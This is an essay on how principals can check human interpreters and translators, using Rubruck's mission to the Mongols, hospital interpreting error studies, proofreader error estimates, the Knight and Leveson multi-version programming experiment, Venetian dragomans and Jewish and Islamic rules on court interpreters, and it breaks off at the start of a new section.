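# Checking Unreliable Interpreters: Second Interpreters, Monitors and Back-Translation

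## How can an interpreter change a message, and what can a listener without the language notice?

An interpreter renders speech from one language into another, and a translator does the same for written text. Each works for a principal, who may be a president, a judge, a party to a lawsuit or a doctor with a patient. The principal does not know the other language, and so needs the interpreter but cannot tell whether the rendering is right. People have long checked interpreters by bringing a second one, or a bilingual monitor who listens to the first and may correct the rendering. In court, one party may hire a check interpreter to watch the official one and raise objections. To check a written translation, another translator can turn it back into the original language for comparison, which is called back-translation. All of these checks take time, cost money or reduce secrecy, and any of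 them can miss an error or flag a correct rendering as wrong.

### Rubruck and his interpreter

William of Rubruck, a Flemish Franciscan friar, crossed the Mongol empire between 1253 and 1255 with a letter from King Louis IX of France. Many of his hosts took him for an envoy, though he insisted he was a missionary. His report to the king, *William of Rubruck's Account of the Mongols*, is unusually frank about working through a bad interpreter.

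Within weeks, Rubruck was having trouble with his interpreter. When Rubruck wanted to preach, the interpreter refused, saying, "I do not know the proper words to use." Rubruck picked up some of the language on the road and then discovered that when he said one thing, the interpreter said something quite different, whatever came into his head. After that, Rubruck preferred to keep silent.

Learning the language is the surest but slowest way to find this out. Rubruck's other grounds for suspicion required less knowledge of the language. At the camp of Sartach, a Mongol prince, a priest seized the party's books and vestments. Rubruck was afraid to dispute this through his interpreter, because the interpreter always wanted the party to hand out presents. This was evidence only of a motive. But later, at the court of the great khan Möngke, Rubruck declined some costly cloth, and the interpreter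 kept it and sold it in Cyprus for eighty bezants.

The first audience with Möngke, in January 1254, went worse. The men who let the party in made the interpreter stand near the drinks, and the butlers served him freely. Rubruck followed the opening of the khan's reply but then could not make out a single whole sentence, and he realized that the interpreter was drunk. He could judge only what the interpreter said to him, because a principal who doesn't know the other side's language can't check how his own words are translated into it. Rubruck learned about that half of the work from a woman from Metz, whom the Mongols had captured in Hungary. She told him people in the camp were saying that the khan would gladly talk with the friars, but that their interpreter was worth nothing. She also knew of a better one, the adopted son of a Parisian goldsmith at Karakorum, who interpreted for Rubruck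 in the months that followed.

Rubruck also came to suspect that the Armenians who had translated the king's letter had made its wording stronger out of hatred for the Muslims. He knew what the letter contained, and the Mongols believed they had read something different.

At the final audience, Möngke Khan asked whether Rubruck had called him a Buddhist. Rubruck repeated what he had said, and Möngke accepted this and blamed the interpreter. The interpreter may have translated badly, but blaming him also let both men drop an awkward subject, and nobody in the tent had a record to check. In his closing advice to Louis, Rubruck wrote that any future ambassador should get the Mongols' replies in writing and bring a good interpreter, "nay, several interpreters."

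### Consecutive and simultaneous interpreting

Rubruck's interpreters worked consecutively, which means they waited for the speaker to pause before translating. In simultaneous interpreting, which international meetings adopted in the twentieth century, the interpreter translates while the speaker is still talking, usually from a booth into the listeners' headphones. If no one present knows both languages, organizers may use relay interpreting, in which one interpreter translates the speech into a third language and another translates that version for the listeners.

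The mode of interpreting affects what a listener can notice. Consecutive interpreting takes about twice as long as simultaneous, but everyone in the room hears the original and then the rendering, and can at least compare their length and tone. The interpreter has to remember more, though, and is more likely to leave things out when a speaker talks for a long time. A simultaneous interpreter has less to remember but far less time, and listeners with headphones barely hear the original.

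Stephen Pearl wrote about these limits in *The Other Three Eighths & the Four 'F's* while he was a staff interpreter at the United Nations. He explained that an interpreter under pressure copes by anticipating what comes next and inferring from the meaning. Names, acronyms and figures can't be inferred this way, so the interpreter either catches them or loses them. According to Pearl, numbers suffer most, followed by acronyms. Large numbers are especially hard to put into Chinese, which has no separate words for million and billion, and Pearl suggested that speakers read them out digit by digit.

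Pearl also described why failures stay hidden. At a symposium on small energy sources in Los Angeles, American experts read dense papers aloud at speed, and participants who depended on the interpreters privately told them that they could not follow. Nobody complained openly, because the organizers wanted a successful meeting, the participants wanted their ministries to send them to the next one, and the interpreters wanted to keep their dignity. Pearl said that complaints usually come from a speaker or a member of the speaker's delegation, and that they concern errors more often than omissions. He was defending his own profession and offered anecdotes rather than counts, but his remark about omissions matters because they are the most common fault in the hospital studies below.

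### The ways a message changes

Most alterations are honest mistakes. *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) describes a physician who said that a patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours. The interpreter told the patient every four hours, which could add up to six grams of acetaminophen a day. Some interpreters make up a word when they don't know the right one. *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* (KFF Health News) gives the example of "ear-o" for "ear," which is "oreja" in Spanish.

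A listener who doesn't know the language can't tell from the interpreter's words that something has been left out. In one of the recordings of Nápoles and colleagues, a clinician said that the patient had no infection and that everything else looked good, then asked about an operation on his face. The interpreter passed on only the question about the operation.

An interpreter may soften a message, keeping its content but reducing its force. Suppose a minister calls an offer an insult, and the interpreter says the minister finds it disappointing. The other side then misjudges how close the talks are to breaking down. An interpreter may also add explanations or opinions. When a patient answered that she had never seen an eye doctor, her interpreter reported this to the clinician and added that it made no sense for diabetes. A clinician who didn't understand Spanish could not be sure whether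 the patient or the interpreter had made that remark.

Some alterations are well meant and may even be right. In *Beyond linguistic fluency*, Arzik Erzurumlu (2026) described interpreting press briefings for a broadcaster at that year's NATO summit in Turkey. When President Trump, speaking of Iran, said "Islamic Republic of Japan," she decided in a fraction of a second to leave out the slip and convey what he meant. She presents this as the kind of judgment that makes human interpreters irreplaceable. Her choice helped viewers who wanted to know American policy on Iran, but it hid the slip from those who wanted to know how the president was speaking that day, and they had no way of knowing. The case also makes it harder to design a check, since a word-for-word comparison would flag her rendering as an error and a comparison of intended meaning would pass it.

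Deliberate distortion is rarer, or at least comes to light less often. In 2004 a sign-language interpreter on Ukrainian television gave deaf viewers a political message of her own instead of interpreting the announced election results. Hearing viewers who did not know sign language saw what looked like normal interpreting.

### Anderson on the person in the middle

The sociologist R. Bruce W. Anderson gave the standard account of why interpreters can change a message. He argued in 1976 that anyone who controls a scarce resource has power over the people who need it, and that an interpreter between two people without a common language controls their only means of communicating. The interpreter can therefore decide what gets through in both directions.

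The argument is that an interpreter's power comes from his position, so an honest interpreter has as much of it as a dishonest one. An incompetent interpreter damages the message just as much, without any motive. The argument also implies that this power depends on how few other people know both languages. Rubruck's first interpreter could say whatever he liked on the steppe, where nobody else in the party could do his job. His reputation soon collapsed in Möngke's camp, where other people knew both languages.

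### How often interpreters make mistakes

The best counts come from hospitals, where researchers can record conversations and have bilingual coders check the transcripts. In a study published in 2012, Glenn Flores and colleagues did this for 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 errors, about 33 a visit, and judged that 18 percent could have had clinical consequences. The review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* gives the share of errors with possible consequences as 12 percent for professional interpreters and 22 percent for ad hoc ones, meaning relatives or staff without training. The share was 20 percent in visits with no interpreter, so using an untrained interpreter had no evident benefit over having none. For professionals with at least 100 hours of training, it was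 2 percent. Years of experience made no measurable difference.

Nápoles and colleagues found a similar number of errors in adult care. They recorded 32 visits to a public hospital clinic in northern California in 2005 and had coders classify 2,944 stretches of speech without knowing the type of interpreter. Thirty percent contained an error. The rate was 54 percent for ad hoc interpreters, 25 percent for professionals in the room and 23 percent for professionals by video. Omissions made up 65 percent of the errors. The average visit had 27 errors, and two internists rated 7.1 percent of all errors as moderately or highly significant, or about two a visit.

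The share of errors judged to matter varies widely between studies. An earlier study by Flores and colleagues put it at 63 percent. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study of an emergency department, put it at about half and attributes part of the variation to differences in who the ad hoc interpreters were. The raters also used different thresholds for which errors mattered, and they were judging from recordings or transcripts what an error might have caused, so the raw frequency of errors is the more reliable result.

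In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026), Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues gave 14 recorded passages of physicians' speech to trained interpreters in six languages. A clinician found a clinically significant error in 4.8 percent of the interpreters' renderings, compared with 33.3 percent for Google Translate's voice mode. The interpreters' figure looks much better than the older ones, but it is the share of passages with a significant error, not the number of errors per visit, and the interpreters worked from recordings, with no patient interrupting.

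In the study by Nápoles and colleagues, clinicians rated the interpreting after each visit on a scale from poor to excellent. Their ratings did not differ significantly by type of interpreter, although the untrained interpreters made errors twice as often. Patients preferred the professionals on video, but gave professionals in the room and untrained interpreters the same average score. Only five visits used untrained interpreters and only five had a professional in the room, so the study could have missed a modest difference. However, bilingual physicians who later read the transcripts rated the untrained interpreters as worse than the video professionals at conveying what clinicians had said.

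### What a principal can do with only one interpreter

A listener can notice some faults without knowing the language. In the California recordings, 14 percent of the errors involved the interpreter answering for someone else. For example, a clinician asks what the problem is, and the interpreter replies at once without asking the patient, who visibly has not spoken. Untrained interpreters answered for others in 16 percent of the coded stretches, and professionals in 1 percent. Other warning signs are a long private exchange that ends in a one-word answer and a reply that does not fit the question.

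A principal can also ask for the same fact in two ways, some minutes apart. A physician who has prescribed two tablets every six hours might later ask how many the patient will take in a day. The right answer is eight, and an answer of twelve would suggest that the interpreter said every four hours. This method catches slips and careless guesses, but it fails if the interpreter misunderstands a term the same way each time, or lies and remembers the lie. A mismatch does not prove bad interpreting, because patients and witnesses sometimes contradict themselves.

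The principal can test whether anything is getting across by asking the other side a question whose answer he already knows, such as the date of an earlier meeting. The interpreter must not know the answer, or he can supply it himself, and the question must look like all the others. Even then, a few questions will probably miss serious errors. If 30 percent of renderings contain some error, as in the California clinic, and errors fall at random, ten test questions have a 97 percent chance of hitting at least one. But serious errors affected only about 2 percent of renderings there, so ten questions would hit one less than a fifth of the time, and it would take more than thirty to reach an even chance. If an interpreter distorts only matters in which he has something to gain, questions about other matters won't reveal it.

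A listener can easily compare the length of a speech with the length of its interpretation, which works best in consecutive interpreting. If three minutes of speech become ten seconds of interpretation, the interpreter may well have left something out. But some languages need more words than others, and a good interpreter may drop a speaker's repetitions. Comparing lengths also won't reveal substitutions of similar length, such as "four hours" for "six hours" or an expression of disappointment for an insult.

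Short turns do more to prevent errors than to reveal them. Pausing after every sentence or two puts less strain on the interpreter's memory and makes a missing sentence easier to spot. But it also slows the conversation, and the interpreter may have to translate the start of a thought before hearing the rest. Short turns do not stop deliberate distortion, because an interpreter can still change the meaning of each sentence.

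A recording lets someone who knows both languages check the interpreter's exact words later, but it doesn't help the principal notice errors on the day. The hospital researchers used recordings to find errors that interpreters had made in front of clinicians. The recording must capture the original speech as well as the interpreter's rendering. The people in the room must also agree to be recorded, and in confidential talks they may refuse.

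### Detecting, deterring and recording

A check on an interpreter can do three things. It can detect a fault while there is still time to correct it, as the bilingual monitors at the Tokyo war crimes trial did when they interrupted the interpreters. It can deter faults, because an interpreter who expects someone to notice them is more careful and takes fewer liberties. It can also leave a record for others to examine later.

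Detection and deterrence don't always occur together. A hidden recorder leaves a record but deters nobody, while a silent stranger whom the interpreter believes to be bilingual may deter him without understanding a word. Deterrence works only on faults that the interpreter could avoid. It might have stopped Rubruck's interpreter from getting drunk during the audience, but it could not have given him the theological vocabulary he lacked. For that kind of fault, the principal needs someone who can detect it, and a second interpreter will do so only if a mistake by one interpreter does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

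A listener who notices bad interpreting may not be able to fix it. On the steppe, Rubruck knew that his interpreter was inventing things but had no one to replace him. At the end of his stay, he asked the khan, Möngke, to make him understand the message for King Louis and to have it written down. The letter was in Mongol, in the Uighur script, and Louis could use it to check what the interpreter had told Rubruck if he could find someone in France or Acre to read it.

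## When does a second interpreter reveal the first one's errors?

Bringing several interpreters, as Rubruck advised, helps only if the second does not make the same mistakes as the first and has no reason to keep quiet about the first one's errors.

### Missed errors, false alarms and shared errors

A checker can miss a real error or raise a false alarm by objecting to a correct rendering. Suppose an interpreter makes 40 serious errors over several days of talks, and a checker who listens to the recording catches 70 percent of them, or 28, and misses 12. If a second checker then catches 70 percent of those 12, three or four errors remain.

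This arithmetic works only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one interpreter does not make a mistake by another more likely. Suppose the interpreter and the checker went to the same school and learned the same wrong equivalent for a legal term. The checker will take the wrong term for the right one. If 10 of the 40 errors are shared, he catches 70 percent of the other 30, or 21, and 19 remain. A second checker who shares those 10 errors lowers the total to about 13, and adding more such checkers cannot lower it below 10.

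| Checkers | Errors left if none are shared | Errors left if 10 are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 19 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

The principal can't easily tell which column applies. He might test a checker by planting errors in a recording, but whoever plants them must know that they are errors. If that person has the same training as the checker, the planted errors will not include the shared ones. The checker will catch 70 percent of the planted errors, and the principal will expect 12 errors to remain when there are 19.

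Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. Suppose the talks contain 1,000 sentences, 960 of them interpreted correctly, and each checker wrongly objects to 2 percent of the correct ones. One checker then catches 28 errors and raises about 19 false alarms. With two checkers and no shared errors, a principal who acts on every objection catches about 36 of the 40 errors but also gets 38 false alarms. If he acts only when both checkers object, false alarms almost disappear, but he catches only about 20 errors.

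Two interpreters who have never met can make mistakes in the same places, because some sentences are hard for everyone. Suppose each of them gets 5 percent of sentences wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one sentence out of 400. But if all the errors fell in the hardest tenth of the sentences, where each interpreter was wrong half the time, both would be wrong in a quarter of those sentences, or one sentence in 40 overall. Pearl's list of what interpreters lose under pressure, such as figures and acronyms, suggests that their errors cluster in this way.

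### Estimating what both checkers missed

Two checkers who each write down the errors they find can estimate how many neither of them found. The mathematician George Pólya published the method in 1976, for two proofreaders of the same text. Suppose the first checker lists 30 errors and the second lists 24, with 20 errors on both lists. The first checker found 20 of the second's 24, or five in six. If he found five in six of all the errors, there are 36 altogether. The two lists contain 34 different errors, so both checkers missed about two.

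If two checkers find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* on both lists, the total number of errors is about *ab*/*c*. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* estimates the number both missed as (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*. If the checkers find 30 and 24 errors, with 20 in common, that is 10 × 4 / 20 = 2. Futility Closet's *Best Laid Plans* (2015) points out that the method works without knowing beforehand how good the checkers are, as long as they work independently. If one checker sees the other's list before finishing his own, the overlap grows and the estimate falls, even though the number of hidden errors may be the same.

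The idea is older than Pólya's article. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes a 1976 editorial note that credits the same estimate to Chandra Sekhar and Edward Deming, who published it in 1949. Demographers use it to estimate vital events, such as births, from incomplete records. The note also mentions a reader's objection that the formula gives no answer when the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero.

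The estimate is less reliable when the lists are short. If only 18 errors had been on both lists, it would have been 12 × 6 / 18 = 4, twice as many. False alarms also distort it, so the checkers should settle which entries are real errors before they count. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) uses a combinatorial model of the two readers to work out how well the estimate performs.

The estimate is too low when there are errors that neither checker can recognize. Suppose the recording also contains ten such errors. Neither checker lists them, so the estimate is still two, but twelve errors remain.

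The formula can badly underestimate hidden errors even when the checkers' shared blind spot is only partial. Suppose there are 36 errors, 20 obvious and 16 subtle. Each checker finds all the obvious errors and four subtle ones, one of which they share. Both lists then have 24 entries, with 21 in common, so the formula estimates 3 × 3 / 21 hidden errors, or less than half an error, when there are actually nine. The obvious errors increase the overlap, which makes both checkers look better at finding subtle errors than they are. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* examines a related estimate that treats all errors as equally easy to find. In one plausible case, with readers who catch 90 percent of errors on average, the true number remaining was 22 times the estimate.

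The estimate will be too high if the checkers look for different things. If one concentrates on figures and the other on legal terms, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict. Two interpreters with similar training are more likely to overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low, so a principal should treat their estimate as a minimum.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming, a method in software engineering, closely resembles hiring several interpreters. Several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If there are only two versions and they disagree, the computer can't tell which is right, but it can fall back on something safe. On the railways around Gothenburg, for example, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results. A principal whose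 two interpreters disagree can similarly ask the speaker to repeat the sentence.

The method depends heavily on how often the versions fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether failures were independent. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work among themselves. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random cases and compared its output with that of another program they had good reason to trust.

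The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst got fewer than 1 percent of the cases wrong. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of such cases would have been only about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed.

The students had often made the same mistakes. The program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and one way is to measure the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults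 involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom can't explain them. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were very similar.

Proponents of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students, objected strongly to Knight and Leveson's experiment. They called the programs casual classroom work with too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also cited a study in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

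The critics also said that their own experiment had produced different results. Among the 82 faults they removed from six programs before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted faults, whereas independence concerns failures, and that two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, later collected data on failures in 20 programs from four universities. Their study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

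Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a majority vote gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but a principal in a meeting can usually stop, so Joseph's objection matters more for interpreters than it did for software. If one interpreter says "fifteen" and the other "fifty," both may be wrong, but the principal knows he has to ask again. It is more dangerous if both give the same wrong number, because their agreement hides the error.

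A second opinion still helped a lot when errors were partly shared, though far less than it would have if they were independent. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on average in about 700 cases per million, and a majority vote among three programs failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about one.

Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs, and it can't be used to estimate how often interpreters share errors. It does show that keeping people apart is not enough to make their errors independent. A few trials can't establish independence either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence in life-critical software, because the failures that matter are too rare.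 The problem is milder for a principal, but if two interpreters make the same serious error in one sentence out of a thousand, a trial of a hundred sentences has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are again writing many versions of the same program now that AI has made code cheap, though AI models can share errors too.

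### When the checker has something to gain

A checker may also notice an error and say nothing. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a related problem in economic theory, in which a decision-maker consults two experts who both have an interest in his decision.

In a simple version of their model, the decision-maker has to choose a number. The best choice for him is a number between 0 and 1 that both experts know exactly, while he knows only that every value is equally likely. He wants to get as close to it as possible, but each expert wants him to choose a number that is higher or lower by a fixed amount, called the expert's bias. Everyone knows these biases. The second expert speaks after hearing the first, and both can say anything without proof or penalty.

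A single expert with a bias of 0.1 would add 0.1 to every exact figure if the decision-maker believed him. The decision-maker knows this and ignores exact figures, so the expert can credibly convey only whether the fact is above or below 0.3. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above." When the fact is exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. He prefers the low choice when the fact is lower and the high choice when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie, but the decision-maker learns very little.

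If the fact is 0.5 and the first expert reports 0.6, a second expert with the same bias also wants 0.6 and will confirm it. Krishna and Morgan proved that when two experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one.

If the second expert's bias is −0.1, he wants a decision of 0.4 when the truth is 0.5, and he will object to a report of 0.6. The first expert expects the objection, so he has less to gain by exaggerating. Consulting both then always helps, but a single round still doesn't reveal the whole truth, because the second expert would object even to an honest report of 0.5 if that moved the decision toward 0.4. Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate, in which the first expert can answer the objection, may reveal all of it.

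The model fits interpreters only in part. Its experts give advice that nobody can verify, but an interpreter's version can be checked against what the speaker said. The speaker can repeat the words, and a third person can settle a dispute by listening to a recording. This leaves the principal better off than the model's decision-maker. However, he also faces a problem that the model leaves out. Its experts know the truth exactly, while interpreters make honest mistakes, and even two interpreters with opposite loyalties may have learned the same wrong word.

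An interpreter working for the opposing side has an incentive to correct only the errors that hurt that side. Suppose a buyer and a seller each bring an interpreter, and the seller will accept 90. If the seller's interpreter tells the buyer 100, the buyer's interpreter has good reason to object. But if the seller's interpreter says 80 by mistake, the buyer's interpreter helps his own side by keeping quiet. The same limit applies to interpreters from opposing delegations.

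An interpreter's bias also doesn't always match his principal's. In Pearl's account of the conference in Los Angeles, the interpreters had their own reason not to admit that the interpreting was failing. Two interpreters from opposite sides may both want a smooth meeting and dislike embarrassing a colleague. They are then biased in the same direction about reporting errors, and the model gives little reason to expect one to expose the other.

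### The Ottoman dragomans

In early modern Istanbul, European embassies dealt with the Ottoman government through dragomans, who interpreted, translated documents, gathered news and often negotiated on their own. Because dragomans advised as well as translated, they resemble Krishna and Morgan's experts more than most interpreters do. The embassies depended on them heavily. The Venetian ambassador, or bailo, typically served only two years and almost never knew Turkish.

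The historian E. Natalie Rothman counted 94 dragomans and apprentices who served Venice between 1570 and 1720. Almost 59 percent were Ottoman subjects, mostly from Catholic families in the city. By the late seventeenth century, no more than a dozen families supplied most of the new apprentices, and these families constantly intermarried.

Venice's interpreter families also worked for its rivals. The Navon, Piron and Parada families had some sons in Venetian service and others with the French, English, Dutch or Habsburg embassies. In 1616 a cousin of Venice's grand dragoman, its most senior interpreter, worked for the Dutch ambassador. Francesco Testa, a French dragoman, had a sister who married a Venetian dragoman and in 1678 was godmother to Testa's son. A family with sons in several embassies had more than one source of income and protection, and could lose some of these if one relative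 exposed another.

The Venetians worried about this, but mainly because they feared leaks. In 1641 two outgoing baili advised against dismissing any dragoman, however badly he did his job, because the French and English would hire him at once. Venice kept Giovanni Piron on its payroll as an apprentice until he was at least seventy-five. His brother was a dragoman for the English, and the Venetian representative was glad that Piron rarely came to work, because that left him fewer secrets to pass on. In 1719 the Venetian Senate forbade dragomans to marry in Ottoman lands without the bailo's permission, and it had to repeat the order for decades.

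It is harder to say whether kinship made dragomans poor checks on one another's interpreting. A French dragoman would not normally have attended a Venetian audience, so he had few chances to correct a relative there, whatever his motives. He was better placed to check written documents. Rothman compares two dragomans' translations of the same sultan's decree and finds that they differ considerably, so a principal with access to both could have learned something from them. Relatives elsewhere could also be useful to Venice, because they brought news from other embassies and from the Ottoman court. Shared interests did not always prevail, however. The Grillo and Tarsia families, who both served Venice, were bitter rivals, so each would have had a motive to report the other's mistakes.

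In an audience, the Ottoman government's own dragoman was the person best placed to catch a Venetian dragoman's error. In 1700, however, the Ottoman grand dragoman Nicholas Mavrocordato married a granddaughter of the Venetian dragoman Ambrosio Grillo. The bailo sent the bride four robes and regarded the match as an opportunity. The marriage gave Venice a friend on the Ottoman side, but it also gave the two interpreters' families a reason to protect each other.

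Fear biased dragomans more directly than kinship did. In 1576 the bailo Antonio Tiepolo complained that his dragoman, as an Ottoman subject, was afraid of the officials he addressed and weakened Venice's arguments when he put them into Turkish. The fear was reasonable, as the Ottomans later executed two of Venice's grand dragomans. A second dragoman from the same community would have had the same reason to soften the message, even if the two were unrelated. Not every dragoman gave in to fear. In 1573, when a provincial governor demanded a thousand gold coins, the dragoman Mateca Salvago told him that money was not a customary gift and that asking the bailo in person would be pointless.

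Common training probably produced shared errors as well. Dragomans' sons learned from their fathers and could consult family collections of old translations, so a mistaken rendering could pass from one generation to the next. Other embassies hired dragomans whom Venice had trained, and may have acquired the same mistakes with them. In 1641 the baili reported that the apprentices' Turkish teacher knew no Italian, and that he and his pupils therefore could not establish what words meant in the other language.

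Venice did try to get interpreters with different loyalties by sending its own young citizens to Istanbul for training. The baili hoped the trainees would speak more boldly than Ottoman subjects. Of the dozens who went in the seventeenth century, only a handful became dragomans. Between 1627 and 1629 alone, Venice banished one apprentice for a crime and lost two others when they converted to Islam.

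## How many interpreters did older courts require?

Venice handled problems with its dragomans case by case. Courts needed general rules, because a verdict could depend on an interpreter's words and the losing side would want to know why the judges had believed the interpreter. Rabbis wanted judges to manage without an interpreter, while Muslim jurists argued over whether a judge needed one or two. In Spanish America, the court supplied the interpreter, and an Indigenous witness could bring a friend to listen.

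### The judge as the check

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled around 200 CE, has the strictest rule, which allows no interpreters for testimony. Under Deuteronomy 17:6, a court may put someone to death only "at the mouth of two witnesses." One reading in the Mishnah takes "mouth" literally, to mean that the Sanhedrin, or high court, "will not hear testimony from the mouth of an interpreter," as the Steinsaltz Center's *Makkot Daf 6a* translates it. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that the judges must know the witnesses' language and hear them without an interpreter.

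The rabbis required two witnesses, but instead of also requiring two interpreters, they expected judges to know the languages themselves. Ohr Somayach's *Maccot 2* links the rule to a list of judges' qualifications that the Talmud, the later body of rabbinic discussion of the Mishnah, attributes to Rabbi Yochanan. The list required members of the Sanhedrin to know seventy languages, traditionally the number of languages in the world. No real court can have met that standard. Another Talmudic ruling, as Rashi understood it, was less strict and allowed a town to have a Sanhedrin if two of the court's members could speak the languages and a third could understand them. In the twelfth century, Maimonides asked only that judges know most languages.

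The difference between speaking and understanding also explains an apparent exception to the rule. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, used an interpreter when some foreigners came before him. The Talmud explains that Rava understood them but did not know how to answer them. He put his questions through the interpreter and listened to the replies himself.

This lets the judge check the interpreter. Suppose Rava asks a witness whether he saw the accused at night, and the interpreter asks only whether he saw him. Rava can hear that the question has changed and stop the interpreter. He can also understand the witness's answer without the interpreter. The Talmud mentions only that Rava understood the foreigners, but a judge who can follow a witness can usually follow an interpreter speaking the same language. Since understanding a language is easier than speaking it, more judges can do what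 Rava did than could question a foreign witness alone.

According to Yeshiva.co, a rabbinical judge today may use an interpreter for his questions if he understands the witness's language reasonably well. The weakness of this rule is that the judge can still confuse two similar words, and he will probably trust his own mistake more than a stranger's. Nobody will correct him unless a colleague or one of the parties also knows the language.

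The rule can also leave a witness unheard if no judge understands him. In a capital trial this may protect the accused, but in a dispute over a debt it could deprive a creditor of his only witness. Jewish law was more flexible about distance. According to Yeshiva.co, a court can send three judges to a witness who lives far away, and they can later testify to what he told them. Almost all authorities hold that a single representative is not enough.

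### Witness or informant

Muslim jurists accepted interpreters in court but disagreed about how many a judge needed. In the ninth century, al-Bukhari compiled the collection of reports about Muhammad and his companions that Sunni Muslims regard as the most reliable. In one of its chapter headings, he asks whether a single interpreter is permissible.

In that chapter, under *Sahih al-Bukhari 7195*, al-Bukhari cites three precedents, each with one interpreter. Zayd ibn Thabit recalled that Muhammad had ordered him to learn the writing of the Jews, and that he then wrote Muhammad's letters to them and read their letters to him. When the caliph Umar asked what a foreign woman was saying, Abd al-Rahman ibn Hatib told him that she was talking about a man who had had unlawful intercourse with her. Abu Jamra said that he used to interpret between the scholar Ibn Abbas and the people. Al-Bukhari adds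 that "some people", whom he does not name, thought a ruler should have two interpreters.

In a fuller version of Zayd's report, in al-Tirmidhi's collection, Muhammad gives the order because he does not trust the Jews with his letters, and Zayd learns their writing in about half a month. That is plausible for a script but much less so for a language. The letters no longer had to pass through people whom Muhammad suspected of having a motive to alter them, but he still had no way of noticing Zayd's own mistakes.

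None of the three precedents quite settles what a court should do. Reading letters differs from interpreting testimony, and Ibn Abbas was a scholar speaking to the public. Umar's question comes closest, but several leading companions were present, and the report does not show that Umar punished anyone on the interpreter's word alone.

Later jurists disagreed about whether an interpreter is a witness or an informant. A witness testifies to something that affects another person's rights, and Islamic law generally requires two. An informant merely passes on a report, and one reliable person is enough. The fourteenth-century commentator al-Kirmani thought the whole dispute was about this classification. In his view, both sides would have accepted one interpreter if they had considered him an informant and demanded two if they had considered him a witness.

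The Shafi'i school and most Hanbalis required two interpreters. The Hanafi school was divided. Its founder, Abu Hanifa, and his student Abu Yusuf accepted one, though Hanafi manuals add that two are better. Another of his students, Muhammad al-Shaybani, required two. Commentators attribute both opinions to Malik, the founder of the Maliki school.

The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama, who died in 1223, gave the best reason for requiring two interpreters. An interpreter, like a witness, tells the judge something that is hidden from him and affects the parties' rights. A judge who would not take away a man's house on the word of one witness should therefore not do so on the word of one interpreter.

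The best argument for requiring only one interpreter is that Muslims already accepted a great deal on the word of single reliable people. Scholars accepted many reports about Muhammad that had passed through one narrator at a time, and they did not expect these narrators to use the formal words of testimony. Also, a witness describes something that happened elsewhere, while an interpreter repeats what someone in the room has just said, so anyone there who knows both languages can object. That is a good argument in a bilingual town, but if nobody else in court knows the language, the judge depends on the interpreter as completely as he would on a lone witness.

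The precedent of Zayd counted strongly against Ibn Qudama's argument. Ibn al-Mundhir, writing around 900, conceded that by analogy with testimony a judge should have two interpreters, but he held that Muhammad's reliance on Zayd alone overrode the analogy. The fifteenth-century commentator Ibn Hajar suggested in reply that a prophet, unlike an ordinary judge, might learn of Zayd's mistakes by revelation.

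When courts treated interpreters as witnesses, the number they required depended on the type of case. In a property dispute, Ibn Qudama would accept one man and two women as interpreters, the same as for witnesses. Proof of adultery required four male witnesses, and he recorded one opinion that such a case needed two interpreters and another that it needed four. Finding four upright men who all knew an uncommon language would often have been impossible. Modern courts still face a similar question about whether an interpreter is a witness when a defendant asks to cross-examine the interpreter.

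### The Christian friend

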